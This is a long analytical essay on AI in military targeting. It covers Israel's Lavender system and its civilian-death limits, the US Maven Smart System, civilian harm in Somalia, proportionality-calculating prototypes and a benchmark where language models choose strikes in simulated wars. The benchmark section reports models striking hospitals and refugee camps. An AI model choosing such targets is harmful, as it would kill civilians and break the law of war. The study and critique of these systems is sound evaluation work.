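- *About 300 for one brigade commander, Ayman Nofal.* This comes from a single anonymous intelligence source.

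The earlier limits are less clear. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, told The Washington Post that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. One of +972's sources said that dozens of deaths had been acceptable for a senior figure in previous operations. The military acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules changed after 7 October but said it had kept to the law.

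Officers called these limits "collateral damage degrees". One source said that under a general directive of "Collateral Damage 5", they could strike every target whose file listed five or fewer expected civilian deaths. The US cutoff value determined who had to approve a strike, whereas the Israeli limits, on this account, served as advance approval. That leaves little room to weigh the importance of a particular target. One officer who used Lavender called the low-ranking men "garbage targets", but the same limit reportedly applied to all of them.

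The limit applied to the estimated number of people still in a building, so a higher evacuation estimate allowed strikes on buildings with more prewar residents. With a limit of five, a building that had 20 residents before the war could not be struck if the program assumed everyone was still there, but it could be if the program assumed 75 percent had left. At the same evacuation rate, a limit of 20 would allow a strike on a building that had 80 prewar residents. Commanders could lower the limit and still approve strikes on crowded buildings if the estimated evacuation rate rose at the same time.

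### Three doubtful facts in one decision

The decision to strike a suspected militant at home depended on who he was, whether he was there, and how many civilians were with him. Assessments of whether he was there were often wrong, according to +972's sources. One source described a man who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved elsewhere with his family by the time the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building at the time. Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a family's home, and the target turned out not to be there.

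A source in +972 Magazine's 2023 investigation said the army sometimes fired on a wide area indicated by phone data, killing civilians, because finding a more exact position would have taken longer. The magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels* describes strikes on vehicles leaving an attack site, carried out without specific intelligence about who was inside.

Suppose the target files for 100 strikes each list one militant and five civilians. Take the reported 90 percent for Lavender, and assume for illustration that the man is at home in 80 percent of the strikes and that the civilian count is right in 70 percent. If the errors are independent, the file is right on all three points about half the time:

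*0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504*

If each strike kills everyone inside, the predicted toll from the files is 100 militants and 500 civilians, or five civilians for each militant. But only 72 of the 100 houses contain a militant, because 90% of the men are correctly marked and 80% are at home (0.9 × 0.8 × 100). If the 30 houses with a wrong count hold 20 civilians each and the other 70 hold five each, the strikes kill 950 civilians, plus eight men at home whom Lavender wrongly marked. That is about 13 civilians for each militant, because the errors lead to fewer militant deaths and more civilian deaths.

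In practice, errors would be correlated. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. The software then tracked the wrong person to the wrong house, so both the identity and the location were wrong. When errors cluster like this, more than half of the files may be entirely right, but each of the others has several errors. A network failure lowers the occupancy figures for a whole district on the same day.

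The files that commanders saw left out much of this uncertainty. A person who scored just above Lavender's threshold was listed the same way as one who scored 99, and an unreliable phone count became a green light. According to The Washington Post, analysts could look up the information behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders didn't state whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. A former senior official said that "everything was treated as the same."

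In previous wars, intelligence staff checked after a strike whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. These checks were the army's main way of finding out how often the files were wrong. According to +972's sources, the army dropped them for junior militants to save time. Sylvia (2025) lists the lack of assessments after strikes among the main concerns about the Israeli systems.

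### The military's account and what outsiders can check

The Israeli military told The Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It said that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and that it uses a variety of methods to assess the expected civilian harm for each target. It rejected outright the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. It told The Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage", and an intelligence official said an officer must sign off on every recommendation.

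The claim about prediction is hard to believe. In a lecture at Tel Aviv University in February 2023, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, described software that found "dangerous people" by comparing them with known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, according to +972, which obtained a recording. Human Rights Watch studied the presentation and believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. But the officer insisted that people make the final decisions.

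The claim about human review is harder to judge, because the military mostly describes its rules while the anonymous officers describe what they did. Both accounts could be accurate, since an officer who listens to a voice for 20 seconds and approves the target has technically reviewed it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tries to reconcile the two accounts and argues that the programs could be a useful start if the military had enough analysts to investigate each name and place they suggested. The two sides disagree about whether the military did this in most cases.

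Outsiders can examine the places Israel bombed and count many of the dead. Airwars reports in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* that it documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. This fits the reports of high limits on civilian deaths, but as with the Ras Isa strike in Yemen, a death toll alone can't show whether the estimate made before the strike was accurate.

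Outsiders cannot inspect the programs, scores or thresholds, or tell which strikes relied on which tool. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the military allows access to its systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) sent the military detailed questions on 13 May 2024 and had received no answer when it published its findings that September.

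The military's target files would settle much of the argument about the accuracy of its estimates, because they record how many civilians it expected to kill. For a random sample of bombed houses, investigators could check the files against the Gaza health ministry's published lists of the dead, which include ages and identity numbers. The ministry does not separate fighters from civilians, and some bodies are still under the rubble, but large errors would be easy to spot, such as an estimate of five civilian deaths for a house where 20 people died.

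## Project Maven and the evidence on AI and civilian harm

The main American counterpart to the Israeli programs is the Maven Smart System, which gathers intelligence on one map, proposes targets and helps match them with weapons. No public source describes it estimating how many civilians a strike will kill. Supporters of such software argue that it can save civilians by detecting people analysts miss. Critics point to Somalia, where one count of civilian deaths in US strikes more than tripled in the two years after Maven arrived. But the rules for strikes there had loosened nine months before its arrival, and the troops who received the software initially disconnected it.

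### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, because its cameras recorded far more than analysts could watch. Google worked on it until employees protested in 2018, and the data company Palantir then became the main contractor. The whole programme is still called Maven, and the platform that military staff use is called the Maven Smart System.

At Central Command, the platform drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Sources for such a platform include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target. A user can then select a target, compare the aircraft or launchers nearby, order the strike and watch the result, all on one screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's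 chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to move the same information by hand between eight or nine systems.

Language models let analysts query the data in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Analysts have used Claude for this, but the Pentagon told its contractors to remove it in 2026 after a dispute with Anthropic over the terms of use. Any replacement will need its own testing, because one model's record is weak evidence of how another will perform.

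Maven has a documented role in choosing weapons. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports Stanley's account that Maven generates courses of action covering the direction of attack and the munitions. Both affect the expected civilian harm, so Maven can change a collateral damage estimate even if it does not calculate one. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, users compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. If the jet that can arrive soonest carries a large bomb, a planner has to notice that a jet arriving later carries a smaller one. The real system may show more, and CSIS notes that it displays information about civilian populations. But Palantir's list of six main capabilities, which is not exhaustive, does not include casualty estimates.

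In a letter of 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term funding in the Pentagon's budget. The change was due to take effect by the end of September, according to Aaj TV's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system, memo says* (2026). Every regional command used the platform by then. The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for the 2027 financial year.

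Stanley said in May that US forces had used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, an opinion article by Hudson (2026), makes the stronger claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. The Reuters story it links to cannot be the source of that number, because it was published on 20 March, before the total was that high. Very wide use is still credible, but "supported" could mean proposing the target or merely showing a tanker aircraft on a map. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how Maven had performed in the war.

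### Software that looks for civilians

Larry Lewis, who had complained in 2018 that nobody calibrated the estimates, later proposed using AI to protect civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, drew on several thousand real incidents studied at the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation. They suggested starting with four tools:

- An alert when someone enters the area around a target, for crews who are concentrating on the target itself.
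- A comparison between the imagery behind the collateral damage estimate and the latest imagery, to catch details such as extra cars beside a building.
- A warning that the vehicle on screen is no longer the one the crew had been following.
- Recognition of protective symbols, such as a red cross or red crescent. Australian forces had already tested this in the field.

In the Kabul strike, an alert might well have made the crew notice the child in the drone footage. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) quotes a post by a member of the Maven team, who asserted that the ten victims would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed AI for drone cameras. That seems too confident. The crew followed the same car all day, so nothing would have triggered a warning about switched vehicles, and better object recognition would not have shown that Ahmadi was an aid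 worker.

A tool for detecting civilians can also be useful at an accuracy that would be alarming in a tool for finding targets. Suppose civilians walk into the area before 50 of 1,000 planned strikes. A detector that catches 90 percent of those cases, and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the other strikes, gives 45 correct alerts and 95 false ones. About two in three alerts are wrong, but each false alarm only delays a strike, provided that crews don't start ignoring the alerts. If two in three proposed targets were wrong and people acted on them, many of the mistakes would be fatal.

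Palantir says it has something close to the first of the four tools. At a 2025 exhibition, its engineers told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*) that their targeting application can use AI to detect civilians passing through an area, whom users might otherwise miss. Its Collateral Concern Check searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. The check always searches the no-strike list, but the customer sets the radius, the other data to search and the number of checks. The engineers acknowledged that the list can be out of date, so they want to add phone locations, social media and reports from aid groups. These are a vendor's descriptions of its product, and neither Palantir nor the Pentagon appears to have published a test of how many civilians the application detects or misses.

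There is less evidence of a tool that checks for changes since the collateral damage estimate. Palantir's brochure *Target Workbench* (2023) advertises warnings about the "decay time of intelligence". These can alert a planner that an image is old, but Lewis and Ilachinski wanted software that would point out changes, such as the new cars in the yard.

The best concrete example of the technology helping is a test on footage from a strike that US forces were about to launch. An analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. Maven detected him in less than a second when it was run on the same video, according to the magazine article *Point, click, destroy*. A 40-second delay can easily determine whether a missile is stopped. Still, this is one case that somebody chose to tell a journalist about, and the account doesn't include the number of false alarms or missed detections.

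Lewis and Ilachinski wrote in 2022 that they saw no militaries seeking tools to protect civilians. Palantir's products suggest this has changed a little, at least among suppliers.

### The vehicle at Barisha

One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, a village in north-western Syria. Most of the surveillance focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

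The vehicle was carrying three men home from work at an olive press, according to Barakat, the 35-year-old survivor. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, blew off Barakat's right arm and partly disabled his left hand. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians, and it never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became known only in 2026, through the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) connected that role with Barakat's account.

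The software seems to have worked correctly at Barisha, since there was a vehicle, but it could not identify who was inside. If Barakat's account is right, Maven had detected civilians passing near a target, as Lewis and Ilachinski's alert is meant to do, and the commander treated them as a threat. The same detection can lead to an attack or prevent one, depending on what people assume about a vehicle when they know nothing else about it. A vehicle approaching during a raid looks dangerous, and without Maven, this one might have driven past unnoticed.

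### The count in Somalia

Barisha is a single case. For a larger sample, Shabibi's investigation, a joint project of The Intercept and Airwars, turned to Somalia, where US forces had long fought al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group. Maven's first algorithms arrived at Baledogle airbase there in December 2017. The investigation compared Airwars' records for the two years before and the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results:

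| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 people. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore reflect the larger number of strikes, and about 19 reflect the higher toll per strike.

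The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is fairly weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, so a few more or fewer would change the comparison. If the true rate of harm had been the same in both periods, chance would produce a gap at least this large roughly one time in four. The rise in the number of strikes, however, is much too big to be due to chance.

The investigation names other factors that may have contributed to the rise in civilian deaths, and says that establishing AI's role from a large sample is "nigh impossible" while the Pentagon so rarely discloses which strikes used it. Its main conclusion is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a fair reading of the numbers. The headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, implies a stronger claim, that AI caused the rise.

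### What else changed

In March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would harm no civilians. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* adds that US forces could now attack anyone they judged to be a member of al-Shabaab, whereas for most of the Obama years they had needed to show that the person threatened the United States. Officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes. The stricter rules applied for about 15 of the 24 months before Maven arrived and for none of the 24 months after, so comparing the two periods largely means comparing two sets of rules.

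The rise in strikes also began too early for Maven to have started it. The US military's Africa Command counted 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 28 by mid-March 2019, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* reported a Pentagon total, from about the same time, of 110 strikes since June 2017. Subtracting the 2018 and 2019 strikes leaves 35, so practically all of the 2017 strikes took place from June onwards. The rate was therefore about five a month from June to December 2017, before or just as Maven arrived, about four a month in 2018, its first year, and more than ten a month in early 2019.

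The software probably did little in that first year. The special operators at Baledogle found it useless and disconnected it, according to Kraus's review of Manson's book. Early versions labelled clouds as flying school buses. The operators later found it sometimes helped them detect people and vehicles, although more than half of its detections were wrong. The jump in 2019 could therefore be a delayed effect of Maven. Africa Command, however, attributed the growing number of strikes to Somali forces becoming more active and better at finding targets.

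Even the count for the earlier period is uncertain, because other air forces were also bombing Somalia. A UN analysis cited by Horn Diplomat described 74 air strikes between January 2016 and October 2017 and classed only 14 as "US supported". Africa Command counted more than twice as many US strikes in 2017 alone. The comparison rests on only 25 deaths, so attributing one or two bad strikes to the wrong country would change the result noticeably.

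On this evidence, looser rules explain the rise in Somalia better than Maven does. Maven may still have made things somewhat worse or better, with the effect hidden by the change in rules.

### A comparison that would isolate the software

For each strike, researchers would need to know whether Maven was in use and whether it found the target, suggested the weapon or only displayed the map. They could then compare strikes from the same months, under the same rules and on similar targets. The number of strikes Maven aided is still classified, according to *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version of the investigation.

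Maven's gradual spread could have provided a good test of its effect on civilian harm. It reached more than 60 sites during 2018, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, so at any moment some units had it and others didn't. If, for example, the share of strikes harming civilians had risen from 14 to 20 percent at sites with Maven and from 14 to 18 percent at similar sites without it, the software would account for at most about two points of the six-point rise. Changes that affected both groups would account for the rest. But reliably distinguishing 14 percent from 20 percent takes roughly 600 strikes in each group, several times more than there were in Somalia.

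There were enough strikes in Iran for a comparison, but if Maven supported almost all of them, hardly any were carried out without it. The Pentagon may instead have to compare strikes by how staff used Maven, such as whether they ran the civilian checks.

Records of strikes would also miss some of the benefit, because an attack that a crew calls off after seeing an alert never enters the data. Replaying old drone footage with and without the software, as the testers did with the shepherd, would help measure this benefit. It would cost little, since the military already has the video. The testers would need to include footage with nobody in it to count false alarms.

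### More strikes, more deaths

Harm per strike also leaves out the number of strikes. If a force carries out 100 strikes that kill an average of 0.5 civilians each, 50 civilians die. If software lowers the average to 0.3 but helps the force carry out 300 strikes, 90 die. To keep the total at 50 over 300 strikes, the average would have to fall by two-thirds, to about 0.17. In Somalia, where strikes rose 2.4-fold, civilian deaths per strike would have had to fall from 0.39 to 0.16 to keep the total from rising.

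CSIS credits Maven with a tenfold increase in the number of targets that US forces could strike in a day. If they struck that many, civilian harm per strike would have to fall by 90 percent for the daily total to stay the same. Commanders apply the law of proportionality to each attack separately, so it does not prevent the total from growing. If 300 strikes killed 90 civilians, each strike might pass the test, and nobody would have to justify the 90 deaths together.

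Whether faster targeting increases the total number of strikes depends on whether the target list is fixed or keeps growing. If a force has a fixed list of 300 targets and will strike them all, doing so in three days instead of three weeks adds no strikes and might shorten the war. This is a reasonable argument for speed, similar to Deptula's complaint that slow approvals gave Islamic State more time to kill. The argument fails if the software keeps adding targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that commanders use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers almost nine months after the first 1,000 strikes.

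The tempo of strikes depends on aircraft and crews as well as software. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reports that the US campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after the tenth day, partly because aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. The analysts thought that planners had also used up their original target list, and that new targets took time to identify and validate. Faster software would shorten the search for new targets, and possibly their validation, but not the time aircraft need for maintenance.

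It is hard to tell from outside how much checking still happens when Maven is used. One officer described to Manson how he approved the algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." But CSIS argues that the platform saves time without sacrificing rigour, because it removes the drudgery of collecting data. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the output of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Taken literally, Cukor's percentages mean that 2,000 people did 60 people's worth of analysis. A cell of 20 could do only a third of that, even if Maven did all the collecting. Cukor's percentages were off the cuff, so this calculation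 is only suggestive.

Hudson proposes that, after credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military suspend the software in comparable missions until an independent review has examined the data and the approvals. Commanders would surely object to losing their main planning tool in the middle of a war, and more strongly the more they depend on it. A narrower rule might be easier to accept. Staff could keep using the map after such a strike but would have to validate by hand every new target from the same data source. This would slow the strikes most likely to repeat the error, such as those based on the same outdated records as the strike on the school at Minab.

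## Models that calculate proportionality

Several research prototypes assess whether the civilian harm from a strike would be excessive. No public source describes Maven doing this. Clara Maathuis, a researcher at the Open University of the Netherlands, has built a series of these prototypes since 2023, some with co-authors. Typically, a user describes the expected harm and the military advantage with labels such as "low" or "high", and the program outputs "proportional" or "disproportional". Maathuis presents the programs as support for human decisions and demonstrates them on invented cases.

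### A verdict from four labels

Two programs from 2026 are the easiest to follow. Maathuis, in *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models*, describes every attack with four labels:

- *Injuries to civilians*: low, medium or high.
- *Deaths of civilians*: low, medium or high.
- *Damage to civilian objects*: yes or no.
- *Military advantage*: low, medium or high.

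This gives 54 possible cases (3 × 3 × 2 × 3), and a set of expert rules assigns a verdict to each. A companion paper, Maathuis's *System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, gives the example of an attack with low injuries, medium deaths, damage to civilian objects and low military advantage, which the rules classify as disproportional. Maathuis doesn't report who the experts were or how often they disagreed.

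The programs learn these rules through reinforcement learning, in which software tries answers and adjusts them according to rewards. In each step, the program receives one of the 54 cases at random and gives a verdict. It gains 10 points if the verdict matches the rule and loses 10 if it doesn't. Maathuis compared two standard algorithms, SARSA and PPO. After training, PPO matched the rules in 100 percent of cases and SARSA in about 44 percent.

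Maathuis describes no separate test cases, so PPO apparently faced the same 54 cases in the test as in training. Looking up each case in the rules would also give a score of 100 percent. PPO's perfect score therefore shows that it can memorise a small table, but it doesn't show whether the rules are any good.

SARSA's score is strangely low. In the companion paper, 34 of the 54 cases are proportional. If both papers use the same table, a program that always answered "proportional" would score 63 percent. The likely cause is the way SARSA updates its rating Q for an answer *a* in a case *s*:

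*new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + 0.9 × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]*

In this formula, *r* is the reward and α sets the size of each adjustment. The term 0.9 × Q(s′, a′) adds 90% of the rating of the program's answer in the next case. This look-ahead mostly adds noise, because the next case has nothing to do with the last verdict. It makes sense in chess, where each move shapes the next position. Maathuis also suspects that the look-ahead is a problem, along with too little exploration. The paper's version of PPO avoids the problem by comparing each reward only with an estimate for the same case.

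The rewards don't match the accuracy either. SARSA was wrong more than half the time, so it should have lost points on average, but its total settled at about +48 points per training episode, close to PPO's +52.

### Grey areas between the labels

Fixed labels create sudden jumps. If "high" begins at ten deaths, estimates of nine and ten deaths can lead to opposite verdicts, while estimates of ten and 100 get the same label. *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Scharringa, 2025) uses fuzzy logic to soften these jumps by letting a value belong partly to two labels.

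Suppose nine deaths count as 60 percent "medium" and 40 percent "high". On a scale where 1 is clearly disproportional, the rule for medium deaths gives 0.3 and the rule for high deaths gives 0.9. The program combines them in proportion:

*0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54*

A neural network then adjusts where each label begins and ends, and how much each rule contributes, until the results fit a set of examples. Maathuis and Scharringa built four versions, with accuracies between 61 and 72 percent. They don't describe the examples, so it is unclear whose judgments the versions were scored against.

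A better test would have several officers and lawyers separately judge realistic strike files that the program had never seen, and then compare their verdicts with the program's. The program's rate of agreement with these people would be measured against their rate of agreement with each other. If two lawyers agree on only 70 percent of the files, a program that agrees with each of them on 70 percent is doing about as well as another lawyer.

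An earlier paper, Maathuis and Chockalingam's *Tackling Uncertainty Through Probabilistic Modelling of Proportionality in Military Operations* (2023), dealt with uncertainty more directly. It presents two Bayesian belief networks, which connect facts and conclusions through probabilities. In such a network, a planner who doesn't know how many people are in a building can enter a probability for each possible level of harm.

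A probability is an improvement on a single label, but it is easy to misread. The legal test is whether the expected harm is excessive, while the network estimates the chance that the actual harm will be excessive. Suppose planners estimate a 90 percent chance of no deaths, which the rules allow, and a 10 percent chance of 70 deaths, which the rules forbid. The network would report a 10 percent chance that the attack is disproportional. The expected toll is seven deaths, which may be excessive for a minor target even though the reported probability is low.

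### Where the military advantage comes from

The two programs from 2026 don't estimate military advantage. During training, the computer picks the military advantage label at random. The companion paper's simulation draws the label from a probability distribution that the user can change, and in the main runs every level is equally likely. In real use, an officer would have to supply the label.

The philosopher Zając (2023) argues that military advantage can almost never be calculated, because it depends on the commander's plan. Destroying a tank that blocks a road matters a great deal if the commander has chosen that road for an offensive, and much less if the offensive will take another road. The four labels don't include the plan. Two officers with different plans could rate the same tank "high" and "low" and both be right.

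The same article criticises an older proposal by J. D. Wright, who sorted harm and advantage into "marginal", "moderate" and "substantial" and compared them in a grid. Zając objects that the grid only moves the argument from the meaning of "excessive" to the meaning of "moderate". The objection applies equally to the 54 cases. Zając also notes that commanders tend to overrate the advantage of attacks they already favour. An officer who wants to strike can rate the advantage "high" and may receive a verdict of "proportional" that looks like an independent check.

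In the companion paper, Maathuis writes that higher military advantage pushes a verdict towards "disproportional", which is the reverse of the law. This is probably a slip in the description, since the example rule rejects an attack with *low* advantage. But if the rules themselves were backwards, PPO could still score 100 percent, because the score measures only agreement with the rules.

### Values that no observation could correct

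Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulate an officer and an AI program assessing proportionality together. In their scenario, a cyberattack would shut down a coastal city's air defences for an hour so that aircraft could get through, but might also cut hospitals' data links. They set the officer's expertise at 0.50, the AI's competence at 0.40 and the uncertainty of the environment at 0.35. The AI starts with a delegated authority of 0.20, which then changes at a rate of

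*0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty*

With starting values of 0.40 for trust and 0.25 for shared awareness, and an uncertainty of 0.35, the rate is 0.18. With an uncertainty of 0.25, the rate would be 0.205, and the scenario gives no reason to prefer either uncertainty value.

Some of these values could be measured. If competence meant the share of past cases in which the AI's estimate was right, someone could check 0.40 against the records. Uncertainty could mean the share of the city's networks whose civilian use nobody had confirmed. Maathuis and Cools describe competence as accuracy and the ability to generalise, and expertise as knowledge of the mission, but they give no scale for either, so a serious mistake by an officer would not show that 0.50 was too high.

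The simulated proportionality score is positive for 44 percent of the planning hour. Maathuis and Cools treat this as a failure to meet a legal standard and conclude that the team should delay, abandon or replan the attack. Caution may well be right, but the law has no rule about how long a score must stay positive during planning.

The model also bases military advantage partly on the AI's authority, so when the officer's trust collapses and the AI loses authority, the advantage drops below zero and the score falls. This link makes little military sense, because shutting down real air defences would be worth about the same whoever had planned it. The 44 percent is false precision, since it depends on that link and on starting values that nobody measured.

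### Language models choosing targets

Language models can propose attacks without a table of rules. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested what three of them would choose to hit in a simulated air war among six fictional countries. In each game, one model controlled all six countries for 14 turns. Each turn, it chose up to three actions per country from a menu of 30, ranging from diplomacy to bombing. Each model played 30 games, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

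Half of the 30 actions were strikes. Five hit military targets, five hit plainly civilian ones such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five hit "dual-use" sites such as bridges and power stations, which can be lawful targets if they contribute to the enemy's military effort.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes on civilian targets per game | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Games with at least one such strike | about 2 in 3 | about 1 in 3 | about 1 in 6 |
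| Strikes on dual-use targets per game | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

The number of civilian strikes per game differed by a statistically significant amount only between Llama and Gemini, and it did not clearly vary by region. Six countries can take up to 252 actions in a game. If all of them were used, even Llama chose civilian targets less than 2 percent of the time, though no deliberate strike on a hospital is acceptable.

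Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use strike a fixed number of deaths, based on the average of three real incidents: 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A single strike can change this average substantially. If a model has made 20 strikes at 12 deaths each, one more strike on a hospital raises the average from 12 to about 21. The rise appeared in all three models, though, and civilian strikes also became more frequent later in the games.

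The benchmark is much better at testing whether models choose forbidden targets than at testing proportionality. It assigns no casualty value to strikes on military targets, yet proportionality matters most for those strikes, such as an attack on a command bunker beneath a block of flats. A model could order that attack in every game without affecting its score.

Drinkall acknowledges that the games may have encouraged violence because half the options on the menu were strikes, and that they left out the uncertain information commanders face. No officers played the same games, so the models' scores can't be compared with human ones. All three models were public versions without military adaptation, and newer models now outperform them. The results are therefore weak evidence about the systems that armed forces use now, but a force could run the same games on any model before adopting it.

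Mavi and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether models would refuse openly unlawful targeting orders. Drinkall considers refusals useful but insufficient, because some problems appear only over a series of decisions. For example, a model might refuse an order to bomb a hospital but propose something similar late in a simulated war that it is losing.

### Letting machines estimate and people decide

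Zając, who writes about the ethics of autonomous weapons, divides the proportionality test into three tasks: estimating the civilian harm, assessing the military advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive. Different people can do these tasks, since commanders already rely on analysts' estimates. Zając argues that software could do the first task at least as well as people because estimating harm is "physics, not ethics". Staff could cover indirect harm by loading the software with a database of power stations, water plants and hospitals.

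The argument that software can model physics well is convincing for blast and fragments, but the estimates for Hawija and Mosul failed for lack of information about what the buildings contained and who was in or near them. Software might find some of that information faster than people do, but it would still need testing against real buildings, even if it models physics well.

Zając judged in early 2023 that no software without human-level intelligence could do the other two tasks. Current language models can discuss a hard targeting case in detail, but that doesn't show that they weigh such cases well, and Drinkall's games don't measure this.

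Zając wants people to judge proportionality in advance. A commander would set the maximum civilian harm that destroying a particular target could justify, and the weapon would not fire if it estimated more. For common equipment, commanders would set a "price tag" every few days, such as the number of civilian deaths that destroying a tank could justify on one part of the front.

Critics reply that nobody can know the value of a target before the moment of attack, and that assigning numerical values trivialises the decision. Zając answers that torpedoes and artillery shells also take time to arrive, so some judgment must be made in advance. Most people would agree that killing 100 civilians to destroy one tank is excessive and that killing one usually is not. This shows that limits are possible, but someone would still have to choose one from a wide range, since limits of three and 30 would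 both fit this view.

The limit should also allow for mistakes about the target. Zając concedes that a weapon may fail to recognise an abandoned tank. If commanders would accept four deaths for a working tank and none for an abandoned one, and a quarter of the tanks are abandoned, the limit should fall to about three (0.75 × 4). Commanders can make that correction only if they know how often the weapon misidentifies its targets.

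The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also distinguishes estimating casualties from judging whether an attack is lawful. The ICRC accepts computerised estimates as one source of information for commanders, and notes that some states already use them, but says people must make the legal judgment and remain accountable for it. It also wants states to legally review decision software that affects how forces use weapons.

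Under this position, the output of Maathuis's programs could inform a commander but could not settle the matter. It would be poor information, though, because the label "disproportional" doesn't show whether planners expect six deaths or 60, or how sure they are. An officer can look up which of the 54 rules produced the label, which is harder with a language model. But to check the rule, the officer still needs the original estimate and an argument about the military advantage, and the label adds little to those.

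### Whether the separation answers Dorsey

Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, thinks numbers can displace judgment even when a person makes the final decision. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) notes that in the US targeting cycle, staff estimate casualties in the third phase and the commander decides in the fourth. By then the commander may be anchored to the estimate, staying close to it even when new information suggests a different conclusion. Commanders who rely on such estimates for years may also lose the ability to judge without them. Dorsey presents these effects as risks and doesn't measure how often they occur in real targeting.

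Dorsey sees the casualty cutoff value as an earlier attempt to express proportionality as a number. That description fits the reported Israeli limits better than it fits the American rule.

Zając's separation fully answers Dorsey's argument that no formula can decide what is excessive, since both leave that decision to people. It does little about Dorsey's concern with anchoring, because the commander still sees the estimate before deciding. Zając's advance limits might help, since a commander who, before seeing the estimate, writes down how much harm a target would justify cannot adjust that limit to fit it. But staff who know the limit would have a reason to produce an estimate just below it, much as planners for Hawija changed the weapons until the result was "Low".

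Dorsey's other main concern is what counts as harm. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026) calls for a fuller understanding of civilian harm and warns that relying heavily on computer models could make such harm seem normal. Separating the tasks doesn't solve this, because someone still has to decide what the estimate includes, which is partly a moral choice.

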